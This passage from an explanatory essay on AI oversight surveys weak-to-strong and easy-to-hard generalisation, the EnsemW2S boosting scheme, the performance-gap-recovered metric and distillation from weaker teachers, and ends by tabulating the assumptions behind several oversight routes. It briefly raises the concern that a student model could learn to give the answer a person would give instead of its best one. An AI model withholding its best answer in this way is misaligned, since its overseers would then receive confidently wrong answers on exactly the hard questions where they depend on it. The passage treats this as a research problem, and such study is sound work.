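The alternative is to train on the labels people can supply and rely on the student to generalise from them. In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger model is the student. In easy-to-hard generalisation, the labels are reliable but cover only easy questions.

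In both cases, the hope is that the student already has most of the ability it needs and that imperfect labels are enough to draw it out. The main reason for doubt, given by Barnes, is that a student trained on people's answers could learn to give either the best answer it knows or the answer a person would give. These are the same on every question that people get right, so the training data fits both equally well. They differ on the hard questions, where the developer most needs the student's best answer.

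Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, combine the two settings. Small models train on easy questions with correct answers and then label hard questions, and a larger student trains on those labels. To strengthen the labels, the researchers train a series of small models on the same easy data, with each new one concentrating on the tokens that earlier ones got wrong. They combine the models' probabilities for each token, giving model t the weight

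α_t = log((1 − ε_t)/ε_t) + log(ε₀/(1 − ε₀))

where ε_t is its error rate on the reweighted training tokens and ε₀ that of the original pretrained model. The formula, which adapts an older method called AdaBoost, gives no weight to a model that is no better than the original. If ε₀ is 40% and ε_t is 25%, the weight is 0.69, and the tokens that model got wrong count twice as much, relative to the others, when the next one trains. At an error rate of 10%, the weight would be 1.79.

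The reported gains for the combined small models are up to 4% on familiar kinds of question and up to 6% on out-of-distribution ones. The student gained less, up to 3.2% and 2.4% respectively. It trained on hard questions with the ensemble's answers, so those questions were in its training distribution, while the small models had to generalise from easy questions to hard ones. In effect, the ensemble is an amplified teacher that labels new inputs outside its own training data.

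Studies of this kind often report the performance gap recovered, which is the student's improvement over its weak supervisor as a share of the largest improvement available:

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If, for example, the supervisor scores 50, the student scores 62 and the same model trained on correct labels scores 70, the student closes 60% of the gap between the supervisor and the model trained on correct labels. Calculating this percentage requires correct labels for the hard questions, so researchers can measure it only where they could have trained on correct labels instead.

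Copying a weaker teacher can also make a student worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter student that initially scored 56.7 on AIME 2024. Its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, had improved through reinforcement learning but scored only 51.3. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50.

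The alternative transfers the change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher. For each token, the student's reward is the log of the teacher's probability after that training minus the log of its probability before. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. Suppose that at some step the small teacher model wrote "check" with probability 0.2 before training and 0.4 afterwards, and otherwise wrote "finish". A student that starts with a 0.5 probability of writing "check" would drop to 0.4 if it copied the trained teacher. If it instead multiplies its probabilities for "check" and "finish" by the teacher's ratios, 0.4/0.2 and 0.6/0.8, and rescales them to add up to 1, its probability of writing "check" rises to 0.73.

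| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The first and last of these students were already better than the teacher on both tests. This is good evidence that a stronger model can use what a weaker one has learned. But the small model had learned from problems whose answers a program can check, and the tests were also competition mathematics, so the larger models did not have to generalise from questions people can mark to questions they can't.

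Evidence on whether training on easy problems helps models solve hard ones is mixed. When Li and colleagues distilled mathematical reasoning, the difficulty of the training problems made little difference. But in Shin and colleagues' three synthetic tasks, training on direct answers helped only where the starting model could already solve many of the harder cases.

### What each route has to assume

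| Route | Source of answers for new inputs | What has to be true | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on arriving inputs | The amplified teacher | The teacher is right about them, and errors made before retraining are affordable | One irreversible mistake |
| Learning the prior | People using z | A usable z exists, a search can find it, and people can judge it | Knowledge that no readable z can hold |
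| Worst-case methods | The existing student, after further tests and training | An overseer can recognise disasters, and the search or proof covers them all | A failure nobody finds |
| Easy or weak labels | The student alone | The intended behaviour is the one the student learns from the labels | Questions on which people are confidently wrong |

Relabelling lets a developer inspect the teacher's work. If she doubts the answer to a 40-digit sum, she can check the four shorter sums and the carries, whereas a student that answers in one step leaves no intermediate steps to check. Checking the work helps only if the subquestions are easier to judge than the original question and the mistake is in one of them.

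Retraining also doesn't remove the need for generalisation, because the student still has to answer new kinds of request between updates using what it has learned so far. If it generalises well, the developer can wait longer between updates or label fewer inputs. Otherwise, she may have to send unfamiliar requests to the amplified teacher, which is slower.
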